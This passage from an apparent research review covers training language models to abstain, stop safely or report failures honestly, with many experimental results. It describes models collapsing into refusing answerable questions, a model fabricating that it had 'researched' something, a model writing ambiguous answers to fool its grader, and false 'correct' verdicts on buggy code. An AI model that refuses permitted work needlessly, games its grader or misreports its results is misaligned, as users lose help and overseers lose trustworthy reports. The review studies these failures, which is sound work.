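Removing the division is evidently not enough, since Mohamadi and colleagues trained without it and still got only a weak response. According to He and colleagues, a second problem is that questions with very large penalties dominate training when the division is removed. At a target of 90%, the rewards are 1, 0 and −9. Multiplying them by 0.1 gives 0.1, 0 and −0.9, which makes the updates smaller without changing the best choice. When He and colleagues scaled the rewards like this from the start, the model never learned to tell the targets apart. When they never scaled them, its abstention rate swung sharply, so they introduced the scaling gradually over the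 run. Longer training may also have helped, since their runs lasted nearly 600 steps, while the single model on MATH had at most 150.

With these changes, one model did respond to the stated target. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems and on reading questions with some of the relevant paragraphs removed, then tested it on eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, its average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. When the prompt required an answer, the model got 57.4% right, compared with 58.2% for a model trained on pass/fail rewards, so it lost little ability. The researchers ran each training setup only once.

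An accuracy of 81% still misses a target of 90%. The model fell furthest short on questions that test memory. On SimpleQA, its accuracy fell short by an average of 38 points across the ten targets, while on GSM8K it met every target. The model could correctly answer only about 5% of the SimpleQA questions, so it should have abstained on almost all of them. Its training may have taught it to detect missing paragraphs and failed calculations, but not to detect when it hasn't memorized a fact.

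Another approach is to train a model to state its confidence and let a program apply the threshold. A study by He and colleagues found little difference in error rates between the two methods when they answered the same share of questions. On MATH with a penalty of 10, however, Mohamadi and colleagues found that direct training got 62.9% of questions right and stated confidence got 42.7%, with nearly equal error rates.

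### Whether penalties only make models timid

A model can make fewer errors just by answering less. If it abstained at random, right and wrong answers would fall in proportion, and the penalty would have taught it nothing about its own reliability. The results of Mohamadi and colleagues allow a check of what each increase in the penalty cost:

| Increase in penalty | MATH: right answers lost | MATH: errors avoided | MedMCQA: right answers lost | MedMCQA: errors avoided |
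|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.9 points | 5.2 points | 18.2 points | 28.0 points |
| 1 to 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 16.0 | 16.7 |
| 2 to 5 | 4.0 | 0.8 | 9.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 to 10 | 19.0 | 2.5 | not reported | not reported |

On MATH, the first penalty reduced errors with almost no loss of right answers. After that, the model lost between about 5 and 9 right answers for each error it avoided, which does look like excessive caution. Whether it is a mistake depends on how much an error harms the user. If one error does as much harm as 10 right answers do good, then losing 19 points of right answers to avoid 2.5 points of errors is still a gain. Raising the penalty from 1 to 2 was a bad trade even at the stated penalty, because the model trained at 1 scores higher than the model trained at 2 when errors carry a penalty of 2.

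He and colleagues saw a similar pattern on problems from the AIME, a difficult mathematics competition. As the stated target rose from a low level, wrong answers fell quickly while right answers hardly changed.

Mohamadi and colleagues also tested whether the models abstained on questions they would otherwise have got wrong. They took the problems on which each model abstained at least half the time and checked how the no-penalty model had done on them. Its answers are a reasonable stand-in for what the abstaining model would have answered, since both started from the same model. On MATH, the model trained at a penalty of 1 abstained on 154 problems. The no-penalty model got 34% of those right, compared with 88.5% overall, so about two thirds of these abstentions probably replaced a wrong answer.

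The model trained at a penalty of 10 abstained on 878 problems, and the no-penalty model got 75% of them right. Most of these abstentions therefore gave up a right answer, though 75% is still below the 91% accuracy needed to make answering worthwhile at that penalty. Abstaining is harder to defend in some individual cases, such as a logic puzzle that the no-penalty model always solved. The model trained with the penalty abstained in 72% of its attempts at this puzzle, and in one of them it stopped just short of the solution.

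Abstentions on medical questions were less selective. The no-penalty model got 38% right on the questions the penalty-1 model declined, compared with 50% overall. A small model may detect a calculation error more easily than an incorrectly recalled fact about a drug, and a penalty can only make it act on uncertainty it can detect.

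## Partial credit for stopping safely, and models that stop trying

An agent that can't finish a task can undo its changes, tell the user that it is stuck, or hand the task to another model instead of leaving broken work behind. Arora and colleagues call these "fallbacks" and give them partial credit. A success earns 1, a fallback earns $c$, which lies between 0 and 1, and an error earns 0. Here $c$ is the honesty payment $h$ from the worked calculation, but there is no penalty. These rewards rank the outcomes correctly, but in several experiments ordinary reinforcement learning with them produced models that always stopped, even on tasks they could do.

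### Why rewards in the right order can fail

As the worked calculation showed, stopping earns more than trying if the partial credit is too high for the agent's success rate, which is often low early in training. Suppose attempts succeed 20% of the time at first and $c$ is 0.4. An attempt then earns 0.2 on average and stopping always earns 0.4, so training favours stopping. With practice the agent might have reached a 90% success rate, and attempts would have earned more than twice as much as stopping, but it attempts the task less and less. Once it attempts the task in only 1% of runs, it succeeds in 0.2% of all runs, and about seven in eight groups of 64 runs contain no success.

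The size of the updates makes this worse. Arora and colleagues prove that when a model becomes nearly certain to end in one outcome, the gradient (the direction and size of the change that training makes) shrinks at least in proportion to the probability left on the other outcomes. A simplified model shows why. It has an adjustable score for each of the three outcomes and converts the scores into probabilities. Training on the average reward changes the score of outcome $o$ by an amount proportional to

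$$p_o\,(r_o-\bar r),$$

where $p_o$ is the outcome's probability, $r_o$ its reward and $\bar r$ the current average reward.

Suppose the model starts with a 5% chance of success, 45% of fallback and 50% of error, and $c$ is 0.4. The average reward is 0.23. The push towards success is 0.05 × 0.77, or about 0.039, and the push towards fallback is 0.45 × 0.17, or about 0.077. A success is worth more, but fallbacks are nine times as common, so the fallback score rises twice as fast. Once fallback reaches 98% and success falls to 1%, the gradient favours success over fallback, but the push towards success is only 0.006, so recovery may take longer than the training run.

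### The maze experiment

Arora and colleagues tested this in mazes on a 15 × 15 grid. The agent, a small neural network with 4 million parameters, could try to reach a goal within 50 steps or walk down a clear passage to a safe square. Reaching the safe square counted as a fallback, and hitting a wall or running out of time counted as an error. Every maze had a route to the goal within the 50 steps, so a good enough agent would never have needed the safe square.

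With $c$ at 0.4, the agent learned to go to the safe square every time within a few updates. This happened with GRPO and with RLOO, a method that compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The division therefore wasn't the cause. The researchers then varied $c$ under RLOO:

| Credit for the safe square | What the agent learned |
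|---|---|
| 0.1 | It stopped using the safe square and made many errors |
| 0.2 | It kept some successes but soon stopped improving, and mostly used the safe square |
| 0.3 and every higher value tested | It always went to the safe square |

The agent's success rate before this training was close to 0.2, so the results match the payoff argument. Attempts earned more than stopping only when the credit for stopping was below that rate. A trainer could only have found the narrow useful range of credit by trial and error, and even within that range the agent stalled.

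Giving the agent a bonus for varying its actions, a common remedy for premature certainty, did not help. The agent still ended up always using the fallback in every GRPO run and in the RLOO runs with smaller bonuses. With the largest bonus, the RLOO runs produced constant errors instead. Setting $c$ to a fraction of the agent's current success rate worked better in the maze, because the credit then rose only as the agent improved.

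### How hard questions can silence a model on easy ones

Training a model on one question also changes its behaviour on others, so learning to abstain on hard questions can make it abstain on easy ones too.

In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on short factual questions, with rewards of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. Abstentions rose quickly and right answers fell. With the smallest batch size, 64, the model soon abstained on every question, and learning stopped because every attempt earned the same reward.

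The most common kind of group that could teach the model anything about abstaining contained only wrong answers and abstentions. Suppose a group has six wrong answers and two abstentions. The average reward is −0.75, so each abstention gets an advantage of +0.75 and each wrong answer −0.25. Favoring abstention is right for this question, but it does harm if the model also becomes more likely to abstain on questions it could answer. Early in training, the model has seen few successes to counter this.

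Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) tested that side effect directly in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B with a penalty for wrong answers. For the model, 80% of the training questions were hard (15 to 35% accuracy) and 20% were easy (at least 90% accuracy). The model's first token had to be one of two symbols, one for answering and one for refusing, so the researchers could measure the exact probability that it would answer.

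On 500 easy questions kept out of training, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten updates in all three runs. The model had not lost the knowledge, because it was still right 94 to 97% of the time when the researchers forced it to answer. The drop came from the reward signal on the hard questions. When the researchers removed that signal in a control run and kept everything else the same, the median stayed at 1.000.

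Some trainers penalize a model for drifting away from its starting version, which should pull it back towards answering. Che and colleagues show that this pull weakens along with the reward's push as the model answers less often. If the model answers with probability $p$, both are multiplied by $p(1-p)$, which falls from 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 to about 0.0001 when $p$ is 0.0001. At the end of the collapsed runs, the measured reward gradient was 0 and the penalty gradient was below $2\times10^{-10}$. In the control run, the reward gradient was 108.

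The average reward can rise while this happens. If the penalty is 1 and the model gets 25% of the hard questions and 95% of the easy ones right, answering everything earns 0.8 × (−0.5) + 0.2 × 0.9 = −0.22 per question, and abstaining on everything earns 0. The rise from −0.22 to 0 would look like progress to a developer, even though answering only the easy questions would earn 0.18.

Collapse isn't always permanent. In one run with the 7B version of the model, the probability of answering fell to about 0.0001 within ten updates and stayed there for roughly 6,000. It then recovered to a median of 1.0, though the mean on the easy questions was only 0.65. Most of the runs in this and the previous section were much shorter than 6,000 updates.

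Collapse is not certain either. Che and colleagues' theory applies only when answering everything loses points on average, the questions share a limited internal signal of confidence, and abstaining is a separate action. The first condition held for the MATH model that Mohamadi and colleagues trained with a penalty of 10, since answering everything would have earned it about −0.26 per question, but it still answered about two thirds of the problems. That model could reason before deciding whether to abstain, which may have given it a better signal than the two-symbol choice did. Che and colleagues did not test free-text refusals, and they chose their mix of questions so that the first condition would hold.

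### The GracefulRL objective

Arora and colleagues' remedy, GracefulRL, changes what training maximizes. For each task, the objective is

$$(1-c)\log P(\text{success}) + c\log P(\text{no error}),$$

where "no error" covers both successes and fallbacks. If $c$ is 0, only success counts. As $c$ approaches 1, only avoiding errors counts.

The logarithm responds to relative changes. Suppose that $c$ is 0.4 and the chance of success rises from 1% to 2%, entirely at the expense of fallbacks. The average reward rises by 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006. The GracefulRL objective rises by 0.6 × log 2, or about 0.42, and it would rise by the same amount if success went from 0.01% to 0.02%. In the simplified model with three scores, the pushes towards success compare as follows:

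| Success / fallback / error | Push under average reward | Push under GracefulRL |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 45% / 50% | 0.039 | 0.59 |
| 1% / 98% / 1% | 0.006 | 0.59 |
| 0.01% / 99.98% / 0.01% | 0.00006 | 0.60 |

In practice, the trainer estimates these probabilities from a group of attempts. The successes in the group share a credit of $1-c$ equally, and all attempts without an error share a credit of $c$. With $c = 0.4$, if one attempt in 32 succeeds, it gets the whole 0.6 credit for success, but if 16 succeed, each gets about 0.04 of it. The two credits add up to 1 for every value of $c$, so no setting dominates training the way large penalties did in the previous section.

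GracefulRL still needs successes to reinforce, and if a group of attempts contains none, the update doesn't move the model back towards trying. The proof that the gradient doesn't vanish applies to exact probabilities, not to estimates from small groups, and in the maze, training did fail when groups were small. With $c$ at 0.8, the model ended up always using the fallback when trained with 16 or 32 attempts per update, but it still succeeded sometimes with 64.

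The GracefulRL objective also has a different optimum from the average reward. Suppose a model can't tell its good attempts from its bad ones, and a fraction $a$ of them succeed. If $a$ is at least $c$, always trying maximises both. If $a$ is lower, the average reward is highest when the model never tries, but the GracefulRL objective is highest when it tries with probability $(1-c)/(1-a)$. With $c=0.8$ and $a=0.5$, that means trying 40% of the time, although each attempt earns 0.5 on average and a fallback earns 0.8. These extra attempts keep the model learning, but they also produce some errors that it would avoid by maximising the average reward.

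In the maze, GracefulRL reached higher success rates at lower error rates than two stronger alternatives, over three runs of 20,000 updates. The alternatives were the credit tied to the success rate and Delightful Policy Gradient, a method designed to escape the same kind of trap.

### Fewer wrong answers in mathematics

Arora and colleagues next trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on mathematics problems, with "I don't know" as the fallback. They trained each model on five values of $c$ together, from 0 to 0.8, and signalled the value with a sentence at the end of each problem. For 0, the instruction was to "always attempt an answer, even if you are unsure", and for 0.8 it was to "be quite careful and avoid guessing".

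Ordinary training collapsed here too. With $c$ at 0.4, the smaller model trained with RLOO ended up abstaining on every training problem. With GracefulRL, it solved 21% of them and abstained on 58%. Tying the credit to the success rate had helped in the maze, but here it failed because the larger model ended up almost never abstaining. Its abstention rate rose to about 30%, then dropped below 0.5% late in training.

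The main result is for the larger model on problems from the 2024 to 2026 AIME competitions. Switching from the boldest instruction to the most cautious one cut wrong answers from 79.1% to 8.9%, and right answers by only 3.1 percentage points. The baseline is the same model told to guess, not a model trained separately with a pass/fail reward, although such a reward gives the same incentive to guess.

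If the model never abstained under the bold instruction, it got 20.9% right. The cautious version got 17.8% right and abstained on 73.3%, so about two thirds of the answers it gave were correct. At $c=0.8$ an answer should be at least 80% likely to be right, so by the stated rewards the cautious version still answered too often. Its average reward was about 0.76 per problem, and abstaining on everything would have given 0.8. Most users would probably still prefer it to a model that always abstains, because it solves some problems.

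The researchers compared GracefulRL with RLCR, a version of the stated-confidence method from the previous section in which a program applies the threshold. (A later section covers how RLCR scores the confidence.) GracefulRL got more problems right at the same error rate for both model sizes. But the researchers trained the RLCR models with ordinary RLOO, so the comparison changes two things at once. The smaller RLCR model also used only three confidence values on the training problems, 0, 0.1 and 0.2, which limited how well a threshold could separate right answers from wrong ones. The larger RLCR model's accuracy on AIME peaked around update 400 and then declined while its confidence became more accurate.

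The caution partly carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, which mixes answerable questions with ones that are vague, unknowable or based on a false premise, the larger model's average F1 score for abstention rose from 0.472 at $c=0.2$ to 0.677 at $c=0.8$. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declines with the share of its refusals that are correct. Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a general-purpose model of the same size, scored 0.590. These figures are less impressive than they look, because 44.7% of the questions were unanswerable and a model that declined all of them would score about 0.62 on the pooled set.

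### Minesweeper

Minesweeper is closer to agent work, because each move is irreversible and changes the information available to the agent. The board had 36 cells and six hidden mines. On each turn the agent revealed one cell, and a safe cell showed how many of its neighbours held mines. A game counted as a success if the agent cleared every safe cell, an error if it hit a mine or gave an invalid move, and a fallback if it ran out of turns first.

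Arora and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 on boards with eight turns and tested it on 500 new boards with twelve turns. The baseline, MaxRL, maximizes the logarithm of the success probability and gives no credit for a fallback.

| Training | Credit $c$ | Success | Error | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxRL | 0 | 67.4% | 17.0% | 15.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 13.4% | 20.6% |
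| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 6.0% | 16.6% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 5.6% | 20.8% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

With $c$ at 0.5, the agent won more games and made fewer errors. Arora and colleagues suggest that learning to play safely led it to positions from which it could still win. The MaxRL agent made most of its errors late in the game, when it had an incentive to guess because a risky move might still win and a safe one earned nothing.

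The gain in success is uncertain. Each value of $c$ had only one training run, and success fell slightly at 0.25 before rising at 0.5. Also, a program could solve the boards by deduction alone, so a careful player never needed to gamble. In a task where some risk is unavoidable, rewarding caution might reduce success more.

### Two other ways to avoid collapse

Gao and colleagues change the reward according to what the rest of the group does. If at least one of eight attempts at a question is right, right answers earn 1, and both errors and abstentions earn −1. If none is right, abstaining earns 1 and errors earn −1. To avoid the early collapse, their method, KARL, starts with a stage in which half of the questions use a plain pass/fail reward. These are the results on the factual questions:

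| Training | Llama-3.1-8B: right / wrong / abstained | Qwen2.5-7B: right / wrong / abstained |
|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 38.7% / 55.3% / 6.0% | 23.0% / 44.5% / 32.5% |
| Pass/fail reward | 56.3% / 43.7% / 0% | 37.0% / 63.0% / 0% |
| Fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 | 34.9% / 11.5% / 53.6% | 11.9% / 5.1% / 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% / 16.7% / 40.6% | 26.3% / 24.2% / 49.5% |

KARL does better than the fixed rewards on the researchers' own reliability score. If the score is instead right answers minus wrong answers, KARL scores higher with Llama (26.0 points against 23.4) but lower with Qwen (2.1 against 6.8). One reason may be that its reward encourages more guessing. If the other seven attempts all give answers, a guess earns more on average than an abstention when its chance of being right is above about 20%, compared with 50% under the fixed rewards.

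When the first stage used only pass/fail rewards, the Llama model collapsed in the opposite way and stopped abstaining altogether. The second stage couldn't reverse this because there were no abstentions left to reinforce. A developer who first trains an agent on pass/fail results and later adds credit for admitting failure could run into the same problem.

Che and colleagues remove abstention from training. The model has to answer every question during training and also learns to estimate its confidence. A program applies the confidence threshold only when people use the model. The researchers took the confidence estimate from the model's internal state, not its written output. On the same mix of questions that had caused the collapse, the 1.5B model answered about 80% of questions, up from 47%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

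This works for a question with one final answer. For an agent that edits files or moves a database, applying a threshold at the end is too late to prevent damage, so the agent has to learn when to stop and how to stop safely.

### How the experiments recognise a fallback

Each of Arora and colleagues' three experiments uses a simple rule to decide whether a run ended in a fallback. The maze agent has to stand on a particular square. The mathematics model has to put the exact words "I don't know" in its answer box. The Minesweeper agent only has to run out of turns, which it can do by revealing the same cell repeatedly. Its only recognised output is the position of a cell. None of these rules involves checking an account of what went wrong.

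The mathematics model does write such an account before it abstains, but the reward does not depend on whether the account is true. In one published response, about making change with coins, the model wrote "Upon researching, I find" that the greedy algorithm fails for certain amounts, although it had no way to look anything up. It ended with "I don't know", which would earn the full fallback credit.

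Gao and colleagues ran into a related problem when they used a language model to judge whether each response was right, wrong or an abstention. The model in training learned to write ambiguous responses, which the judge could count as right if they contained the right answer and as abstentions if they didn't. They solved this by searching for set phrases such as "I don't know" before the judge saw the response. This fix suits short answers better than a coding agent's report, which may admit one failure and hide another.

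Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or long tasks, and they acknowledge that a suitable fallback can be hard to define. When an agent gives up on a database move, a program could compare the restored database with a backup and award $c$ if they match. That check would not show whether the agent told the user the truth about why the move failed.

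## When a claim of success cannot be checked

Tests can prove that a program is faulty but not that it is correct. To train an agent to say "correct" when that is true, a trainer therefore has to reward a claim that no test can confirm, and false claims then get the same reward. Bottman and Oblomkov calculated how large a reward a model needs in this situation to keep reporting proven failures, and compared their answer with the results of about 50 training runs.

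According to the worked calculation, no reasonable reward for honesty can beat a false claim that is certain to earn the full reward of 1. The trainer can instead reward unchecked claims with less than 1.

### The rewards for "correct" and "buggy"

In the code task, a model reads a short program and answers "correct" or "buggy". If it answers "buggy", it must also give a counterexample: one call to the program's function with specific arguments. The checker runs this call on both the program and a reference solution. It accepts the counterexample if the reference solution runs without error and the program returns a different value, crashes or times out.

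| Program | "Correct" | "Buggy", counterexample works | "Buggy", counterexample fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | $b$ | cannot happen | 0 |
| Buggy | $b$ | $r$ | 0 |

A "buggy" verdict with a working counterexample is like an honest failure report with the evidence attached, except that the model is judging someone else's program. Let $p$ be the probability that the model's counterexample works when it calls a buggy program buggy. The honest verdict earns $pr$ on average, and the false verdict always earns $b$.

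The researchers knew which programs were buggy because they had made each bug by changing one place in a correct solution, for example by swapping a comparison or shifting a range by one. The reward for saying "correct" does not depend on whether the program is buggy, so false claims are rewarded by design. In ordinary agent training, a false claim is rewarded only when the grader makes a mistake. A grader that accepts 20% of false claims at a reward of 1 gives them the same average reward as $b = 0.2$. But an agent in ordinary training could learn to fool its grader more often, whereas $b$ stays fixed.

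### The threshold from one group of answers

Suppose that GRPO samples $n$ answers about one buggy program, of which $k$ say "correct" and $n-k$ say "buggy". The group's average reward is expected to be

$$\frac{k\,b+(n-k)\,pr}{n}.$$

Subtracting this from the average reward of each kind of answer gives the expected advantages:

$$A_{\text{correct}}=\frac{n-k}{n}\,(b-pr),\qquad A_{\text{buggy}}=\frac{k}{n}\,(pr-b).$$

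Both fractions are positive whenever the group contains both verdicts, so the mix of answers affects only the size of the push. Its direction depends on whether $pr$ is larger than $b$. This suggests a simple baseline, in which honest verdicts survive training when

$$\frac{pr}{b}>1.$$

For example, if $p=0.66$ and $b=0.5$, $r$ must be above 0.5/0.66, or about 0.76. Suppose five of eight answers falsely say "correct" and three honestly say "buggy". If $r$ is 0.6, an honest verdict gets an average reward of 0.396, so its expected advantage is −0.065, while a false verdict's is +0.039. If $r$ is 1, an honest verdict gets an average reward of 0.66, and the expected advantages become +0.10 for an honest verdict and −0.06 for a false one.

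A trainer can estimate $p$ before training by sampling answers from the model and running the checker on them. The baseline then predicts how the run will end if $p$ stays the same and training on other programs doesn't interfere, though neither condition holds exactly.

### Seven conditions and the measured thresholds

Most of the runs used a logic task in Datalog, a simple rule language. Each instance gives some facts and rules, such as "a and b give c" and "b and c give d", and asks whether a goal follows. A model should support the answer "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a refutation, which lists what does follow and leaves the goal out. A checker can test both, so the trainer could reward only valid proofs and refutations. To recreate the problem with code, the researchers gave a reward of 0.6 for "derivable" without a valid proof. A valid proof received 1, a valid refutation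 $r$, and an invalid refutation 0.

The third task was GSM8K with the option to abstain and a penalty for wrong answers. Here "I don't know" earns the certain payoff, so $pr/b=1$ is Chow's rule, and a collapsed model abstains on every question.

Each condition in the table below combines a task and a starting model. "Depth" is the number of levels in a Datalog proof. "Sharpened" models had already been trained with rewards only for valid proofs and refutations. The "collapses" column gives the nearest ratio at which every run with the checker collapsed, and the "survives" column gives the nearest ratio at which every such run survived. Each seed is a separate run with the training data in a different order.

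| Starting model | $p$ before training | Collapses at $pr/b$ | Survives at $pr/b$ | Seeds at each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 2, 4 |
| Datalog, depth 2, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 | 1, 1 |
| Datalog, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 | 1, 2 |
| Datalog, depth 3, sharpened | 0.77 | none found | 1.07 | –, 3 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1, 1 |
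| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 | 1, 1 |
| Abstention, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 | 2, 1 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. Of the six complete ranges, four contain 1, and the other two lie slightly below it. This is good agreement for a prediction with no fitted constants, but 8 of the 13 measured endpoints used only one seed each, and the ranges for code are too wide to locate the threshold precisely. The models had only 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, and the runs lasted 30 to 200 updates. The threshold has not been tested on larger models or open-ended work.

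### A checker compared with a lottery

Two of the ranges lie below 1 because $p$ can rise during training. The checker rewards only refutations that work, so the model gets better at writing them. To test whether this explains the surviving runs, Bottman and Oblomkov repeated some Datalog runs with a lottery in place of the checker. The lottery gave an "underivable" verdict the reward $r$ with probability equal to the starting model's success rate, whether or not the refutation was valid. Honest verdicts therefore had the same average reward at the start in both versions.

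The table shows the share of underivable goals that the models called underivable at the end of training.

| Starting model and ratio | Matched pairs | With the checker | With the lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depth 2, 0.80 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Depth 2, 0.93 | 1 | 76% | 0% |
| Depth 2, 0.95 | 4 | 68–85% | 0–1% |
| Depth 3, 0.92 | 3 | 20–47% | 0–0.2% |
| Depth 2, 1.07 | 1 | 94% | 87% |
| Depth 2, 3.0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

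All nine lottery runs that started below the threshold collapsed. Of the nine matching runs with the checker, five survived, two collapsed, and two had done neither when training ended. A survival difference this large would arise by chance about 1.5% of the time.

At a ratio of 0.95, a refutation has to work 81% of the time to earn as much on average as the false claim, and the starting model's refutations worked 77% of the time. The false claim therefore earned more in mixed groups at first, and in one run the share of honest verdicts on underivable goals fell as low as 6%. But under the checker the success rate of refutations rose to 86 or 87%, after which honest verdicts earned more and became common again. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race, since the collapse is permanent if honest verdicts disappear before the success rate passes 81%, leaving none for training to reinforce.

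The success rate could also have risen because the model stopped attempting the harder refutations. The researchers checked this by comparing each attempt with the starting model's record on the same goal. By the end of the runs at 0.95, attempts were valid about 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's, and only about 1 of those points came from attempting easier goals.

*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason why the lottery produces no such improvement. It models training with a checker that makes errors, and finds that the outcome depends on the share of right answers the checker accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. If the difference is positive, the model improves, and errors mostly just slow it down. If it is negative, wrong answers come to dominate, and if it is zero, training favours neither right nor wrong answers. In the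 depth-2 runs, the lottery rewarded 77.2% of valid refutations and 77.3% of invalid ones, so the difference was practically zero.

The abstention runs show a similar effect. With a penalty of about 2.9 for a wrong answer, answering scores better on average than abstaining only above 75% accuracy, and the model started at 70%. It passed 75% within 40 updates and still answered 94% of the problems at the end. With a penalty of about 9.4, it needed 90% accuracy and never got above 80%. Both runs with this penalty ended with the model abstaining on at least 99% of the test problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

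Close to the threshold, the outcome of a single run is partly luck. Two Datalog runs at 0.93 were equally honest for the first 30 updates, but only one survived, and it had fallen further at first. Bottman and Oblomkov built a simulation of the race and fitted it to runs at other ratios. It gave a 15 to 59% chance of survival over 100 updates at 0.93, depending on how it modelled the optimizer, and a 100% chance over 160 updates at 0.95. They recorded the prediction for depth 3 before those runs finished. It gave each run with the checker a 4 to 13% chance of surviving and each lottery run no chance, and none survived. The simulation predicted whether runs would survive better than it predicted their course, since the real runs at 0.95 fell further and ended less honest than the simulated ones.

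### Why honesty can fall first and recover later

Half of the programs in the code task are correct. For these, the verdict "correct" earns $b$ and "buggy" earns 0, so training rightly pushes the model towards "correct". The model gives its verdict at the start of its answer for both correct and buggy programs, and an update that makes "correct" more likely on one program also makes it more likely on others. Training on correct programs therefore encourages false claims that buggy ones are correct.

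Bottman and Oblomkov derive how strong this pull is. To a first approximation, one update makes the model more honest about buggy programs when

$$\tilde p\,r>(1+\kappa)\,b.$$

The pull from the correct programs is $\kappa$, which is the product of three factors:

$$\kappa=\frac{W_o}{W_t}\times\frac{c}{b}\times s.$$

Here $W_o$ and $W_t$ measure how many correct and buggy programs still get mixed verdicts. A program that the model labels "buggy" with probability $h$ contributes $h(1-h)$, which is 0.25 when both verdicts are equally likely and 0 when the model always gives the same one. The coupling $s$ is how far an update on correct programs moves the verdict on buggy ones, compared with an update on the buggy programs themselves. The reward difference between the right and wrong verdicts on a correct program is $c$, which equals $b$ in the code task. The weighted rate $\tilde p$ is the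 success rate $p$ with more weight on programs that still get mixed verdicts.

Before training, the coder model had a measured $s$ of 0.89 and $W_o/W_t$ of 1.04, so $\kappa$ is about 0.92. Its weighted success rate was 0.67, compared with a plain rate of 0.735. With $p$ as the plain rate, $pr/b$ must therefore be above about 2.1 for honesty to rise from the first update. If $b=0.3$, the reward for a working counterexample must be above about 0.86, compared with only 0.41 under the baseline.

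The pull weakens as training goes on. Once the model calls nearly all correct programs correct, the answers in each of their groups all give the same verdict and get the same reward, so these groups no longer push the model in either direction. At a ratio between 1 and about 2.1, the share of buggy programs called buggy should therefore fall and then recover, if enough honest verdicts remain. At a ratio of 1.25, the coder called 66% of buggy programs buggy before training, 26% after 10 updates, 0% after 30 and 39% after 100. Phi's share fell from 65% to 7% and recovered to 49% by update 200. Neither run had finished recovering, so the evidence that ratios just above 1 are enough for code is incomplete.

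A trainer can't identify a permanent collapse from the early part of a run. At update 30, the coder's runs at 1.25 and 0.95 were both at 0%, but the run at 0.95 never recovered.

To test this explanation, the researchers repeated the coder's run at 1.25 once, with the correct programs removed from training. After 10 updates the coder called 92% of buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% when training included correct programs. But by update 30 it also called every correct program buggy. The correct programs therefore cause the early fall, but they also teach the model when "correct" is the right answer.

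Honesty dipped much less in the Datalog models. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, the depth-2 model fell from 99% honest to between 84 and 94%, then rose to between 94 and 98%. The verdicts on derivable goals settled within 13 to 18 updates.

### What happens when the payment is too high

The baseline would allow any reward above the threshold, however large. But training on buggy programs also affects the model's answers on correct ones, so a large reward for saying "buggy" about buggy programs makes the model more likely to say it about correct ones. From the measured couplings, Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that this effect should dominate at ratios above about 2.15 to 2.2. They trained both code models at ratios above and below this ceiling. The table gives figures for update 100, except for Phi's run at 1.25, which lasted 200 updates.

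| Ratio $pr/b$ | Coder: buggy called buggy | Coder: correct called correct | Phi: buggy called buggy | Phi: correct called correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 66% | 80% | 65% | 74% |
| 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 3% | 100% |
| 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 49% | 94% |
| 2 | 74% | 79% | 66% | 78% |
| 3 | 93% | 45% | 87% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, the models found more of the bugs but labeled about half of the correct programs buggy. Earlier in that run, the coder labeled only 13% of correct programs correct. The test set is half buggy and half correct, so accuracy is the average of the two columns. The coder's accuracy was 73% before training, about 77% at a ratio of 2, and 69% at a ratio of 3. Phi's went from about 70% to 72% and back to about 70%. Even the best ratio improved accuracy only slightly, so $r$ mainly changed whether the models missed bugs or rejected correct programs.

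A simple payoff calculation also predicts too many "buggy" verdicts at high ratios. If the model gives a program a probability $u$ of being buggy, "buggy" earns $u\,pr$ on average and "correct" earns $b$, so "buggy" is the better answer when $u$ is above $b/(pr)$. That cutoff is one half at a ratio of 2, but at a ratio of 3 "buggy" is the better answer even when the chance of a bug is just over one third. A model that couldn't tell the programs apart, and gave each a one-half chance of being buggy, would switch from always answering "correct" to always answering "buggy" at a ratio of 2. This is close to the 2.1 above which honesty rises from the start and to the ceiling of about 2.2. The gap between those two values may therefore be narrow because these models separated buggy from correct programs poorly before training.

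On Datalog, the high reward did little harm. At a ratio of 3, the depth-2 model still called 98% of derivable goals derivable. A correct "derivable" verdict with a valid proof receives a reward of 1, instead of the 0.6 for an unsupported claim, so training favours the right verdict more strongly. The calculated ceiling on the ratio is about 4, and no run used a ratio that high.

Training on debugging has a similar side effect in larger models. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters to repair buggy programs, rewarding them only for passing the tests. Before and after this training, they also asked the models to fix programs that were already correct. The share left unchanged fell from 30.6% to 19.3% for the smallest model, from 36.6% to 30.7% for the middle one and from 31.1% to 26.9% for the largest. The result resembles that of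 the coder run without correct programs, but is much less extreme. The models also broke a somewhat smaller share of the correct programs after training, so many of the extra edits were unnecessary but harmless.

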